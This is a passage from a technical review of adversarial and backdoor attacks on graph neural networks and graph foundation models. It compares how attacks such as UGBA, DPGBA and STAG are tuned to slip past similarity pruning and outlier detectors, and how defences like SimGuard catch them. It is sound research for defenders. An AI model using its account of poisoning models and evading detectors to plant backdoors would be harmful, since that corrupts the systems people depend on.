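The ranking of the two defences reverses when nodes are injected at test time. On OGB-arxiv, Dai and colleagues found that TDGIA, an attack on an already trained model, succeeded on 42% of targets with GNNGuard and 66% with pruning. On Flickr, the figures were 56% and 77%. This is consistent with the explanation above, since a test-time attacker can't influence the learned representations. But Dai and colleagues don't report TDGIA's success rate without a defence, so we can't tell from these figures how much either defence helped.

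### When genuine neighbours are unlike

All these checks assume that genuine edges join similar nodes. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Jo, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tests that assumption on six graphs, two of them heterophilous. Its attacks add edges between existing nodes and inject no new nodes. In most tests the added edges equal 10% of the original number, and one attack also deletes edges. The results therefore show how well a defender can recognise a false edge when the features at both ends are real.

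The table shows the range of AUROC across attacks. Homophily here is the share of edges that join nodes of the same class. SVD simplifies the graph's overall pattern of links and checks how well each edge fits the simplified pattern. LEO is a learned edge scorer that Jo and colleagues propose.

| Graph | Homophily | Cosine similarity | SVD | LEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.81 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.67–0.82 | 0.87–0.94 |
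| LastFM Asia | 0.87 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.31–0.89 | 0.85–0.94 |
| Squirrel | 0.21 | 0.45–0.52 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.93–0.98 |

LastFM Asia is a real friendship network whose features reflect the artists each user likes. It is the closest of these graphs to the fake-account example, and cosine similarity works about as well there as on Cora. An AUROC of 0.84 still means that in 16% of random pairs of one genuine and one false edge, the genuine edge looks more suspicious.

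Squirrel is a graph of Wikipedia pages about squirrels, joined when they link to each other. Its features record which nouns appear on each page. Linked pages are no more alike than unlinked ones by this measure, so pruning would probably remove genuine and false edges at about the same rate. Against one attack the AUROC was 0.45, which means the false edges tended to look slightly more natural than the genuine ones.

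LEO learns which nodes tend to link in a given graph, so it doesn't have to assume that neighbours are alike. It needs no examples of attacks. It starts by treating every existing edge as genuine, though some may be false, and learns to tell these edges apart from an equal number of sampled unlinked pairs. In each pass through the data, it drops the lowest-scoring edges from the genuine group so that false edges have less influence on what it learns. After training, a low score marks an edge that doesn't fit the graph's usual pattern.

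Each score combines estimates from an ordinary GNN, a GNN that runs on a graph of inferred relationships, and a direct measure of closeness such as cosine similarity. LEO learns how to weight the estimates for each pair of nodes, so it can rely less on similarity where similarity is uninformative.

LEO's success on Squirrel depends little on features, however. SVD matched or slightly beat it against three of the four attacks, and a simple model that used only each node's edge count scored between 0.89 and 0.97. An injected node with one or two edges provides much less structural evidence than an established page with dozens, so LEO's scores on Squirrel may not carry over to node injection.

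Link-pattern checks can also mislead. Against one gradient-based attack on LastFM Asia, SVD scored 0.31 and the edge-count model 0.25, both far worse than guessing. Cosine similarity, which compares features, scored 0.84, so replacing it with either link-pattern check would have made detection worse on that graph.

### Comparing each node with its neighbourhood

A defender can also score whole nodes instead of edges, for example by their feature homophily, but the result depends on which node the defender scores. Suppose the user at (1, 3) has 30 friends with the same features. Every account except the fake one has the same number of edges, and the defender corrects for the fake account's extra weight. Linking the fake account at (9, 1) lowers the user's homophily only from 1.00 to 0.997, but the fake account's own homophily is 0.42 because the user is its only neighbour.

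Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, adapt this comparison to graphs where neighbours differ in predictable ways. For each feature, they measure whether genuine nodes tend to agree or disagree with their neighbours' average. If the nodes tend to disagree, the method flips the sign of that average before comparing it with the node being checked. This makes the comparison useful for features with a consistent negative relationship between neighbours, but not for features with no relationship.

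Their full detector, CB-RBM, learns the relationship from nodes that the defender assumes are legitimate. It measures how much better the model can account for a node's features once it knows the neighbours' average:

$$\text{CB} = \sum_j \Big[\text{softplus}(w_j \cdot x + \hat{c}_j + b_j) - \text{softplus}(w_j \cdot x + b_j)\Big]$$

Here $x$ holds the node's features, $\hat{c}_j$ is the neighbourhood's contribution to the model's $j$-th internal unit, $w_j$ and $b_j$ are learned values, and softplus$(z)$ is $\log(1 + e^z)$. If the neighbourhood contributes nothing, the two terms cancel and the score is zero. In one trace on a graph of Ethereum wallets, a typical legitimate wallet scored 1,046 and an injected one scored 28.

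Bayram and Cordy tested four kinds of injected node on 153,477 Ethereum wallets and 10,984 Reddit users. The last two columns give the share of injected nodes caught at a threshold that flags about 5% of legitimate nodes.

| Injected node | Features | Neighbourhood | Ethereum | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated injection | Fraudulent | Random noise | 100% | 97.2% |
| Feature camouflage | Legitimate | Random noise | 100% | 98.2% |
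| Sybil | Fraudulent | Existing neighbours plus 50 decoys with near-legitimate features | 100% | 100% |
| Relation camouflage | Fraudulent | Existing neighbours plus the ten best-connected legitimate nodes | 96.8% | 88.2% |

With learning, AUROC was at least 0.97 in every case. Learning made a large difference on Ethereum, where the sign-corrected cosine alone scored between 0.67 and 0.84. On Reddit, where features and neighbourhoods agree more strongly, the cosine alone scored between 0.89 and 1.00.

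The two kinds with random neighbourhoods are easier to catch than a realistic injected node. Bayram and Cordy use random noise as the average of the neighbours' features, whereas a fake account linked to a real user has that user's features as its neighbourhood. In a separate test, fraudulent nodes were given an ordinary legitimate neighbourhood. The detector's combined score, which is its detection rate multiplied by the share of legitimate nodes it correctly leaves alone, fell from 0.94 to 0.11 on Ethereum and from 0.92 to 0.63 on Reddit. On Ethereum, then, detection depends mostly on whether the neighbourhood is abnormal and very little on whether the node fits it.

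The detector also did worse on real offenders with their actual connections, with an AUROC of 0.84 for phishing wallets and 0.54 for banned Reddit users. On YelpChi, a graph of genuine and fraudulent reviews, fraudulent reviews fit their neighbourhoods slightly better than genuine ones. The detector's AUROC there fell to between 0.75 and 0.79 for three of the four kinds of injected node, and a GraphSAGE model trained on labelled fraud did better on all three.

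Bayram and Cordy exclude backdoors and other attacks that alter the training graph or its labels, but they do test what happens when fraudulent nodes are included in training data assumed to be legitimate. With 10% fraud in that data, detection of relation camouflage on Ethereum fell from 80.5% to 39.0%, while detection of the other three kinds stayed at 100%. On Reddit, detection of relation camouflage barely changed, from 65.5% to 66.0%. None of this fraud was optimised to corrupt the detector, so a deliberate poisoning attack could do more damage.

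## What does a similarity constraint cost the attacker?

An attacker who expects a similarity check can design fake nodes to pass it. In the best-matched tests, this often weakens the attack by only a few percentage points against models that don't check similarity, and it restores much of the attack's effect against models that do. But on a graph of products that people buy together, the constraint more than halved the damage to one model. Many published comparisons don't isolate the constraint's effect, because the constrained and unconstrained attacks also differ in other ways.

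### A penalty or a reward

UGBA, the backdoor that Dai and colleagues built to survive pruning, starts from a rule about individual edges. Every edge the attacker creates for target node $i$, including those between trigger nodes, must have a cosine similarity of at least $T$:

$$\min_{(u,v) \in \mathcal{E}_B^i} \text{sim}(u, v) \ge T$$

A pass-or-fail rule gives the trigger generator no hint about which way to adjust a failing edge. During training, UGBA therefore replaces the rule with a penalty that shrinks as the edge improves:

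$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{v_i \in V} \; \sum_{(u,v) \in \mathcal{E}_B^i} \max\big(0, \; T - \text{sim}(u, v)\big)$$

Suppose $T$ is 0.8 and a trigger has three edges with similarities of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.6. The penalty is 0.2, all from the edge at 0.6, so raising the other two similarities would not reduce it. The generator minimises its attack loss plus $\beta$ times this penalty. The sum covers every node in the training graph, so the generator also learns to produce inconspicuous triggers for nodes it encounters only later.

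Chen and colleagues apply a constraint to test-time injection, and theirs takes the form of a reward. They considered simply deleting any injected edge that broke a similarity limit. But unconstrained optimisation makes the injected nodes so unlike their targets that this would delete every injected edge. Their harmonious adversarial objective (HAO) instead subtracts a weighted homophily term from the loss that the attacker minimises:

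$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}} - \lambda \, \frac{1}{|V_{\text{atk}}|} \sum_{u \in V_{\text{atk}}} h_u$$

Here $V_{\text{atk}}$ is the set of injected nodes and $h_u$ is the feature homophily of node $u$. UGBA's penalty is zero once an edge's similarity reaches $T$, whereas this reward keeps growing with similarity. The reward also depends on an average, so several nodes with high homophily can offset one with very low homophily. Neither formula guarantees that a trigger will pass a defender's check. If $\beta$ or $\lambda$ is too small, the attack still produces edges that a defender would prune.

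### UGBA compared with GTA

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) against a GCN, a widely used GNN that takes a weighted average over each node's neighbours. Dai and colleagues poisoned 10 nodes in Cora, 40 in Pubmed, 80 in Flickr and 160 in OGB-arxiv.

| Graph | UGBA's $T$ | Pruning threshold (approx.) | GTA, undefended | GTA, pruned | UGBA, undefended | UGBA, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
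| Cora | 0.5 | 0.1 | 98.9% | 17.7% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Pubmed | 0.5 | 0.2 | 92.8% | 28.8% | 96.3% | 93.0% |
| Flickr | 0.5 | 0.4 | 99.9% | 0% | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.8 | 0.8 | 75.2% | 0.1% | 98.8% | 94.0% |

Pruning stops GTA on OGB-arxiv here, as it did with 2,400 poisoned nodes, while UGBA loses less than five points. UGBA's largest loss comes on the one graph where $T$ equals the pruning threshold, which leaves no margin for triggers that fall slightly short of $T$. This explanation fits Pubmed less well, since UGBA loses three points there despite a wide margin.

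On OGB-arxiv, UGBA also beats GTA by 23.6 points when there is no defence. This gap combines the effect of the similarity constraint with that of target selection, because UGBA selects its targets carefully, whereas GTA picks them at random. The comparison therefore can't show whether making triggers less conspicuous also makes them more effective. A 30-point gain from better targets and a six-point loss from the constraint would produce almost the same result as a 24-point gain from better targets and no loss from the constraint.

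The effect of the similarity constraint is slightly easier to see on Cora and Flickr, where GTA already succeeds on about 99% of targets, so choosing better nodes to poison can add little. UGBA does no better than GTA on Cora and three points worse on Flickr. With GraphSAGE as the model on Cora, UGBA succeeds on 92.7% of targets, compared with 99.5% for GTA. The constraint may therefore lower the success rate by zero to seven points, but the two attacks also poison different nodes, which could account for some of the difference.

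The penalty adds little computing time. On OGB-arxiv, training took 41.8 seconds for UGBA and 37.7 for GTA. The penalty may slightly reduce clean accuracy, which for the GCN was 63.9% under UGBA, 65.8% under GTA and 65.6% with no attack. One reason may be that a more similar trigger needs a larger weight, as in the earlier example of a trigger hidden in an unused feature, and that weight can also affect genuine nodes. UGBA's choice of targets could equally explain the drop, and the other three graphs show no comparable gap between the two attacks.

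### Removing only the penalty

Dai and colleagues ran a matched comparison. In one version, they set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the penalty, and kept UGBA's method of choosing targets. In another, they kept the penalty and chose targets at random. In a third, they removed both the penalty and the selection method. They retuned the settings for each version to make the comparison fair.

They plotted the results for Pubmed and OGB-arxiv but gave no exact numbers. They report that under pruning with label discarding, full UGBA beat both versions without the penalty by a large margin, which shows that the penalty helps against that defence. Finding out whether the penalty lowers ASR when no defence is running would require comparing UGBA with the version that lacks only the penalty, and they don't comment on that gap. They also report that choosing targets at random lowered ASR and made it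 vary more between runs, which supports the suspicion that target choice explains part of UGBA's lead over GTA.

Dai and colleagues varied $T$ only against a GCN that used pruning and label discarding, trying values from 0 to 1 on Pubmed and from 0.6 to 1 on OGB-arxiv. The attack succeeded only when $T$ was above about 0.2 on Pubmed and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv, roughly the pruning thresholds for those graphs. An attacker therefore has to guess the defender's threshold, and they suggest using the average similarity of the graph's edges as a guide.

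They tested only the defended model because they assumed that $T$ and $\beta$ affect only how noticeable the triggers are. That is the same as assuming that stealth doesn't reduce attack success. The unused-feature example gives a reason to doubt this. At $T = 1$, a trigger node's feature vector would have to point in exactly the same direction as the target's and could differ only in length.

### Paying with extra trigger nodes

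An attacker can also pay for similarity with a larger trigger. In the unused-feature example, suppose the attacker links $k$ trigger nodes to the target instead of one, each with similarity $c$. The model then needs a weight of

$$w > \frac{4/k + c}{\sqrt{1 - c^2}}$$

One node at a similarity of 0.8 requires a weight above 8, while three nodes at 0.95 require only 7.3. By adding nodes, the attacker can therefore use triggers that are both closer to the target and easier for the model to learn.

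Dai and colleagues varied the number of nodes per trigger on OGB-arxiv:

| Nodes per trigger | Undefended | Pruning | Pruning and discarding labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 77.7% | 65.2% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 94.4% | 95.1% |
| 4 | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 97.8% | 93.8% | 89.0% |

Adding a second node to the trigger raises ASR by 16 points without a defence and by 29 under the stricter defence. With 160 targets, the second node requires 160 more fake accounts during training and one more for each later attack. Further nodes bring no clear gain, and five-node triggers do a little worse. This may be because a larger trigger has more internal edges, each of which must also pass the check.

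Every row includes the similarity penalty, so the table doesn't show how much the penalty reduces attack success. It does show that limiting trigger size reduces success more when the attacker must also get past a defence. If a platform makes fake accounts so expensive that attackers can use only one per target, UGBA's success under the stricter defence falls from about 94% to 65%.

### A matched test with injected nodes

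Chen and colleagues provide the most complete matched comparison, running five injection attacks with and without the homophily reward against the same trained models. The attacks aim to cause errors in general, so the results are each model's accuracy under attack, and lower is better for the attacker.

On Cora, the attack injected 60 nodes with up to 20 edges each, which increased the number of edges by about 23%. After plain PGD injection, the best homophily defence was GNNGuard, with 83.08% accuracy. After the constrained version, GNNGuard's accuracy was only 44.02%, and the best defence was RGAT, which applies the same principle to a GNN with learned neighbour weights. RGAT had 52.60% accuracy, down from 79.28% after plain injection and below the 61.75% of a simple model that ignores edges.

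The next table covers the same two models on four graphs. One is a GCN with no similarity check, and the other uses a faster version of GNNGuard. Chen and colleagues trained both on deliberately disturbed features to make them more robust. Citeseer is another citation network, and Computers is the graph of products bought together.

| Graph | No similarity check: plain PGD | No similarity check: constrained | Similarity check: plain PGD | Similarity check: constrained |
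|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 71.1% | 71.1% | 85.4% | 54.0% |
| Citeseer | 58.0% | 58.8% | 73.6% | 47.5% |
| Computers | 55.0% | 63.3% | 85.8% | 55.6% |
| OGB-arxiv | 56.0% | 60.0% | 68.0% | 36.8% |

Without a similarity check, the constraint doesn't weaken the attack on Cora, but weakens it by about one point on Citeseer, four on OGB-arxiv and eight on Computers. The constraint strengthens the attack by 26 to 31 points when there is a check. An attacker who expects even a modest chance of a check would therefore do better on average with the constraint.

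How much the constraint weakens an attack also depends on the attack and the model. MetaGIA, which uses gradients to choose its edges, reduced RobustGCN's accuracy on Cora to 63.5% without the constraint and 69.8% with it. The constraint weakened attacks most on GAT, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. On Computers, the ATDGIA attack cut the accuracy of one version of GAT from 92.1% to 53.3%. With the constraint, it cut accuracy only to 73.8%, so the damage fell from 39 points to 18.

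Another version of GAT on the same graph gave the opposite result. Its accuracy was 67.6% under plain PGD and 54.9% under constrained PGD, so the constraint helped the attacker even though this version has no explicit similarity check. It was trained on disturbed features and may have learned to give unusual neighbours little weight. A model can apparently acquire something like a similarity check through training.

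With a small budget and chosen targets, the similarity constraint barely weakened the attack. On OGB-arxiv, Chen and colleagues injected 120 nodes, less than 0.1% of the graph, to attack 800 selected nodes. A GCN with no similarity check had about 30% accuracy under both plain PGD and the constrained version. GNNGuard had 69.2% accuracy under plain PGD but only 13.9% under the constrained version.

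Results were less consistent on Chameleon, a heterophilous graph. The constraint reduced the accuracy of the best homophily defence from 61.9% to 52.8%. But average accuracy across all models was 33.2% under plain PGD and 38.0% under constrained PGD, so an attacker using PGD who didn't know which model the platform used would have done better without the constraint. For the other four attacks, the constraint lowered average accuracy by a further 0.8 to 3.9 points.

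Two choices in the experiments may make the similarity constraint seem to weaken the attack less than it does. Chen and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 8 and looked for ones that didn't weaken the attack on their substitute model, a three-layer GCN. A small drop in attack success against similar models is therefore partly a result of how they chose $\lambda$. In most of the attacks, they also capped the attack loss to keep it from swamping the homophily term, so the constrained and plain runs could differ in the cap as well as the constraint.

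### Increasing the weight

The fixed-model example explains why a little similarity can be cheap. An injected node at an angle $\theta$ to the target gains $\sin\theta - \cos\theta$ for class B, and its homophily is $\cos\theta$ because the target is its only neighbour. With the reward added, the attacker chooses the angle that maximises

$$\sin\theta - \cos\theta + \lambda\cos\theta$$

| $\lambda$ | Similarity to the target | Gain for B per injected node | Nodes the attacker needs |
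|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.71 | 1.41 | 3 |
| 0.5 | −0.45 | 1.34 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 1.25 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0 | No number works |

Going from 0 to 0.5 raises similarity by 0.26 and reduces the attacker's gain by only 5%. The loss is small because the unconstrained attacker is at the top of a smooth curve, where a small step in any direction lowers the gain very little. Going from 1.25 to 1.5 raises similarity by about 0.2 but removes nearly 40% of the remaining gain. A defender who prunes only negative similarities therefore reduces the attacker's gain moderately, and each further increase in the threshold reduces it by more than the last.

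Chen and colleagues report a similar trade-off when they varied $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ increased, the attack did slightly less damage to an undefended GCN and more to models with homophily defences. At the largest $\lambda$ they tested, both kinds of model were still less accurate than the simple model that ignores edges. The attack evidently never became harmless, whereas in the example it does at $\lambda = 2$. The example's values of $\lambda$ aren't comparable with theirs, because the right scale depends on the size of the attack loss.

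### Limits on feature range and type

Cosine similarity doesn't measure whether a feature value makes sense. An account with −3 friends or half a post per day might still satisfy a similarity constraint. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds two limits. Each changed value must lie between the smallest and largest values in the data the attacker is altering, and it must be of the right type, such as a whole number for a count.

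The ABARC attack alters existing nodes and injects no new ones. It changes the 30% of a node's features that matter most to the model's prediction. Its similarity limit compares the node's new features with its old ones, so the altered node may still be unlike its neighbours. ABARC also cuts the node's edges to neighbours with a similarity below 0.5, which stops them from diluting the trigger. An attacker who controls only fake accounts could not change an existing node's features or cut its edges in this way.

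On Cora, ABARC succeeded on 95.9% of targets against a GCN, the same rate as GTA and slightly above UGBA's 93.7%. The range and type limits that ABARC uses for stealth may still reduce its success, with the loss offset by its ability to edit genuine nodes and delete their edges. Dong and colleagues report no run without those limits, so their effect on success is unknown.

In node classification, ABARC's success barely changed as the similarity threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9. One likely reason is that the threshold seldom restricted the attack. In the ABARC paper's example, a node with ten features has a similarity of 0.82 to its original version after the change, well above the threshold of 0.5, so removing the threshold would have made no difference there.

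In contrast, ASR fell noticeably as the similarity threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.99 when the model classified whole graphs, such as molecules, and the attacker changed the features of 20% of the nodes. This comparison varies only the threshold, but even the loosest setting places some limit on the attacker.

A more realistic limit could reduce the attack's success much more. In Dong and colleagues' molecule example, the attack gives two atoms an atomic number of 6 and a valence of 1. Both values are whole numbers within the observed range, but atomic number 6 is carbon, which normally forms four bonds. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that ABARC can't achieve a high success rate if each atom's electrons must match its bonds, so a basic chemical validity check would hinder the attack more than the three statistical limits do.

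### Clean labels with borrowed features

*A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task* (Xing, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents CGBA, an attack designed to be inconspicuous by borrowing features from genuine nodes. Its trigger is the set of largest feature values from the best-connected training node in the target class. CGBA copies these values into the same positions in other nodes of that class and doesn't change any labels or edges. After training, the attacker copies the trigger into a node from another class.

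Pruning often made this attack stronger. For GraphSAGE on Cora, ASR averaged 68.9% over the seven possible target classes before pruning and 87.4% after it. Xing and colleagues explain that the trigger is inside the target node, so pruning removes only genuine edges. The node then has fewer neighbours to dilute its altered features. In a separate sweep on Cora with a single target class, raising the pruning threshold to 0.5 increased ASR from 74.3% to 96.2% and reduced clean accuracy by 15.9 points. There were exceptions, such as one attack on Flickr whose ASR fell from 98.6% to 48.7% after pruning.

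Xing and colleagues ran a matched test of clean labels, comparing CGBA with a version that poisons randomly chosen nodes and gives them the target label. Averaged over classes with GraphSAGE, keeping the labels clean lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 15 points on Cora, six on Pubmed and about one on each of the other two graphs. For one class on Cora, ASR fell from 98.5% to 47.6%. When the labels are correct, the model can already predict a node's label from its ordinary features, so it is less likely to learn the trigger.

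Another of their comparisons seems to reverse the usual trade-off. Putting the same trigger values in random positions cut average ASR on Cora from 80.4% to 39.9%, so the more natural trigger was also more effective. But the natural trigger consists of features typical of the target class, and copying them into another node could push even an unpoisoned model towards that class. Some of CGBA's success may therefore not come from the backdoor. Running the same triggers on a clean model would show how much.

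None of these comparisons varies neighbour similarity alone, so they don't show whether preserving it reduces attack success. The claim that CGBA preserves similarity is also more convincing for training than for the later attack. During training, the attacker puts the trigger into nodes of the class it came from, but later puts it into nodes of other classes, whose neighbours are less likely to share the trigger's features.

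*Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a different attack also called CGBA. The attack poisons target-class nodes that have few edges and that the model is unsure about, then designs feature triggers that raise the model's confidence in the target class. Two added constraints limit disruption to the graph's structure. Xia and colleagues report a 100% success rate against GraphSAGE, with at most half a point of lost accuracy. Both constraints were in place for that result, so they don't necessarily prevent success, but the result doesn't show how much of the attacker's budget they use up.

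### Graph foundation models

A graph foundation model is pretrained on many graphs, and users then adapt it to their own. An attacker who releases such a model doesn't know which graphs it will be used on, so a fixed trigger that blends into a citation network may stand out in a shop's customer data. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with GFM-BA, which generates a new trigger for each target.

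The trigger has three nodes, all linked to one another, with identical features, so their similarity to each other is exactly 1. This avoids UGBA's difficulty with edges inside its triggers. Only the link to the target can look odd, and the generator receives one reward for the cosine similarity across that link and another for moving the target's representation towards one of several reference points. The attacker later uses a few trial queries to find which reference point produces the desired label.

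Luo and colleagues call this a backdoor, but the generator trains against a model whose weights stay fixed. The attack is closer to test-time injection than to data poisoning, so a similarity constraint should reduce attack success more here, as it does against any fixed model. They report that GFM-BA outperforms earlier attacks on three foundation models, but it differs from those attacks in much more than its similarity reward. A matched baseline would keep the reference points and the three-node trigger and drop only that reward.

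Some foundation models derive each node's features from a text, such as a paper's abstract or a user's biography, so the attacker can only use feature vectors that a readable text can produce. STAG, the attack in *Trojaning the Alignment* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026), first optimises the trigger's features and then retrieves readable text to stand in for them. The retrieved text won't match the optimised features exactly, which may make the attack less successful. STAG also tries to keep the number of edges per node around the target close to its original value.

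The retrieved texts imitate the target class, so they may differ from the node they attach to. For example, a fake biology paper linked to a physics paper could be readable and still fail a similarity check. Readability and similarity are separate constraints, and meeting one may make the other harder to meet.

Lin and colleagues compare STAG with two older attacks on three foundation models. CrossBA alters only the graph and succeeded on 26% to 43% of targets on Cora and OGB-arxiv. PoisonPrompt alters only the text and succeeded on 2% to 31%. Both attacks also often ruined the model's accuracy on clean data. CrossBA, for example, cut one model's clean accuracy on Cora from 67.3% to 13.8%. STAG alters both the graph and the text and also controls the text encoder, so beating either attack wouldn't show how much using readable text lowers its success rate. Measuring that would require comparing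 STAG with its optimised features against STAG with the retrieved texts, on the same models and with the same budget.

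## Do nodes that pass a similarity check pass other tests?

Nodes that pass a similarity check often fail other tests. The check compares an injected node with the node it is linked to, and a node can match that neighbour while differing from genuine data in other ways. Its feature values may be far too large, it may be nearly a copy of the attacker's other nodes, or it may fit badly into its neighbourhood as a whole. Attackers can train their nodes to pass some of these tests with little loss of attack success, but experiments seldom run all the tests on the same nodes.

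### Right direction, wrong size

Cosine similarity ignores length, as the account at (10, 30) showed. The similarity penalty that gets UGBA past pruning therefore does nothing to discourage large feature values, which make the attack stronger. Zhang and Dai (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, found that UGBA's triggers point in the same direction as their targets but have unusually large feature values. When they plotted Pubmed's features in two dimensions, the triggers of both GTA and UGBA lay far from the genuine nodes.

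To find such nodes automatically, they used DOMINANT, an outlier detector built on an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. It learns to rebuild common patterns better than rare ones, so a large reconstruction error marks an unusual node. DOMINANT measures this error for both a node's features and its links.

Suppose the platform's autoencoder never outputs more activity than its busiest genuine user has, at (2, 6). It might rebuild the user at (1, 3) as (1.1, 2.9), with a squared error of 0.02. Its closest possible output for the account at (10, 30) is (2, 6), with a squared error of 8² + 24² = 640.

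Zhang and Dai trained DOMINANT on the poisoned graph, removed the 3% of nodes with the largest errors, and applied the same cut-off to nodes that arrived after training. On Pubmed, with 40 target nodes, this reduced GTA's success rate from 86.6% to zero and UGBA's from 92.3% to zero. The success rate of SBA-Samp, which copies features from genuine nodes, fell only from 30.4% to 29.6%, but it was already low. The removed 3% of the training graph was about 477 nodes and the triggers contained only 120, so at least about three quarters of the removed nodes were genuine. Clean accuracy still changed by no more than 0.3 points.

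The exact zeros are suspicious because even a model without a backdoor misclassifies some nodes, so a few targets should receive the target label by accident. Zhang and Dai may have counted an attack as failed whenever the detector removed its trigger. When Pan and colleagues ran the same defence, GTA still had a success rate of 59.6% on Cora and 40.0% on Pubmed, while UGBA's rate fell to zero on Cora and 23.5% on Pubmed.

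The timing of detection also matters. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied DOMINANT only to the training graph in *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks*. On Cora, it found every UGBA trigger node linked to a target, yet the attack still succeeded on every target. Removing the triggers left the false labels in place, and a strong trigger can also mislead a model that never trained on it, as in test-time injection. The defender therefore has to keep checking new nodes after training.

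### Training triggers to look typical

DPGBA, the attack that Zhang and Dai propose, trains its trigger generator against a detector of its own. The detector $f_d$ outputs the probability that a node is genuine. It learns to tell genuine nodes from triggers while the generator learns to fool it:

$$\min_{\theta_g} \max_{\theta_d} \; \sum_{v \in V_s} \log f_d(v) + \sum_{g \in T_P} \log\big(1 - f_d(g)\big)$$

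Here $T_P$ is the set of triggers, and $\theta_g$ and $\theta_d$ are the parameters of the generator and the detector. The detector gets 20 updates for each update of the generator.

DPGBA first runs DOMINANT on the clean graph and keeps only nodes with ordinary reconstruction errors in $V_s$. This excludes the outliers that occur in real graphs. If the detector learned to accept them, the generator could imitate them and produce nodes that fail an actual outlier check.

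Triggers trained this way were less effective, because a model learns an unusual trigger more easily than an ordinary one. To compensate, Zhang and Dai rewarded triggers that give different targets similar representations, close to those of genuine nodes in the target class. They also gave more weight to targets that the attack had not yet flipped. The table shows the resulting success rates, averaged over three GNN designs.

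| Graph | UGBA, undefended | UGBA, outlier detection | DPGBA, undefended | DPGBA, outlier detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 95.1% | 0% | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| Pubmed | 92.5% | 0% | 92.6% | 91.8% |
| Flickr | 94.9% | 0% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| OGB-arxiv | 98.2% | 0% | 95.1% | 92.4% |

Outlier detection lowers DPGBA's attack success by one to three points. Without a defence, DPGBA does about as well as UGBA. Making injected nodes look typical evidently lowers its success, but the two additions to its optimisation make up the loss. In a test on Flickr, giving the detector more weight during training lowered undefended success. Removing the reward for similar representations also lowered it on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv.

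DPGBA also kept a success rate of at least 90.9% against a GCN under each of five other graph outlier detectors. Most of these also rely on reconstruction error, so the results are weaker evidence of generality than if the five detectors used different methods.

### Passing one test and failing another

Pan and colleagues ran both defences on both attacks, with 40 to 565 target nodes depending on the graph:

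| Attack and defence | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGBA, pruning | 97.3% | 100% | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| UGBA, outlier detection | 0% | 23.5% | 0% | 0.04% |
| DPGBA, pruning | 20.8% | 40.7% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| DPGBA, outlier detection | 94.1% | 99.6% | 99.3% | 96.9% |

Apart from DPGBA on Flickr, each attack passes the test it was designed for and largely fails the other. A DPGBA trigger resembles genuine nodes in general, but nothing makes it resemble the particular node it attaches to. DPGBA's 20.8% on Cora is far below the 93.8% that Feng and colleagues found after pruning, so the outcome must also depend on how experimenters train the attack.

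An attacker can try to pass both tests. When Zhang and Dai added UGBA's similarity penalty to DPGBA, the attack's success rate after pruning was still 88.6% to 94.7%. However, the outlier-detection results they report alongside are identical to those for DPGBA without the penalty against a GCN, so the two tests may not have used the same triggers.

Liu and colleagues also combined the two attacks. They report a success rate on Cora of 95.7% under either defence and 96.3% without a defence. But their outlier-detection results for the combined attack on Cora and Citeseer match those for plain DPGBA to two decimal places on all three measures. Nodes can probably pass both tests, but neither experiment clearly demonstrates it.

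### Triggers that resemble one another

Even if every trigger looks typical, the triggers may all look typical in the same way. Liu and colleagues therefore compared triggers with one another. For each trigger node $i$ linked directly to a target, they calculated its average cosine similarity to the other $n-1$ such nodes:

$$C_i = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i \rVert \, \lVert x_j \rVert}$$

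They calculated the same average for clean nodes and repeated the comparison for GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on six graphs: Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed, Flickr, OGB-arxiv and Physics, a co-authorship network. They found what they call over-similarity on all six. On Cora, almost all the GTA and DPGBA triggers shared a single set of features. UGBA's triggers varied more but were still more alike than clean nodes, and also resembled genuine nodes in distant parts of the graph.

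Fake accounts can each pass a similarity check against their targets and still be unusually alike. Suppose one target has features (1, 3) and another, in a different part of the network, has features (3, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.6. A fake account with features (2, 2) has a similarity of 0.89 to each target, so an attacker can attach one such account to each and pass a threshold of 0.8. The two fakes have a similarity of 1. Genuine friends of the two targets would probably differ from each other, as the targets do.

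Reusing one pattern also helps the attacker, because the model has to learn only one association. DPGBA may make its triggers even more alike by rewarding similar representations across targets.

SimGuard, the defence that Liu and colleagues build on this finding, first groups nodes with nearly identical features. It flags a group only if its members also have almost the same number of edges. The second condition protects genuine nodes on graphs such as OGB-arxiv, where many ordinary papers have very similar features. Because UGBA's triggers may not form such tight groups, SimGuard also measures each node's average distance from a sample of $m$ presumed clean nodes $y_i$:

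$$G(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\lVert x - y_i \rVert_1}{\lVert x \rVert_1 + \lVert y_i \rVert_1}$$

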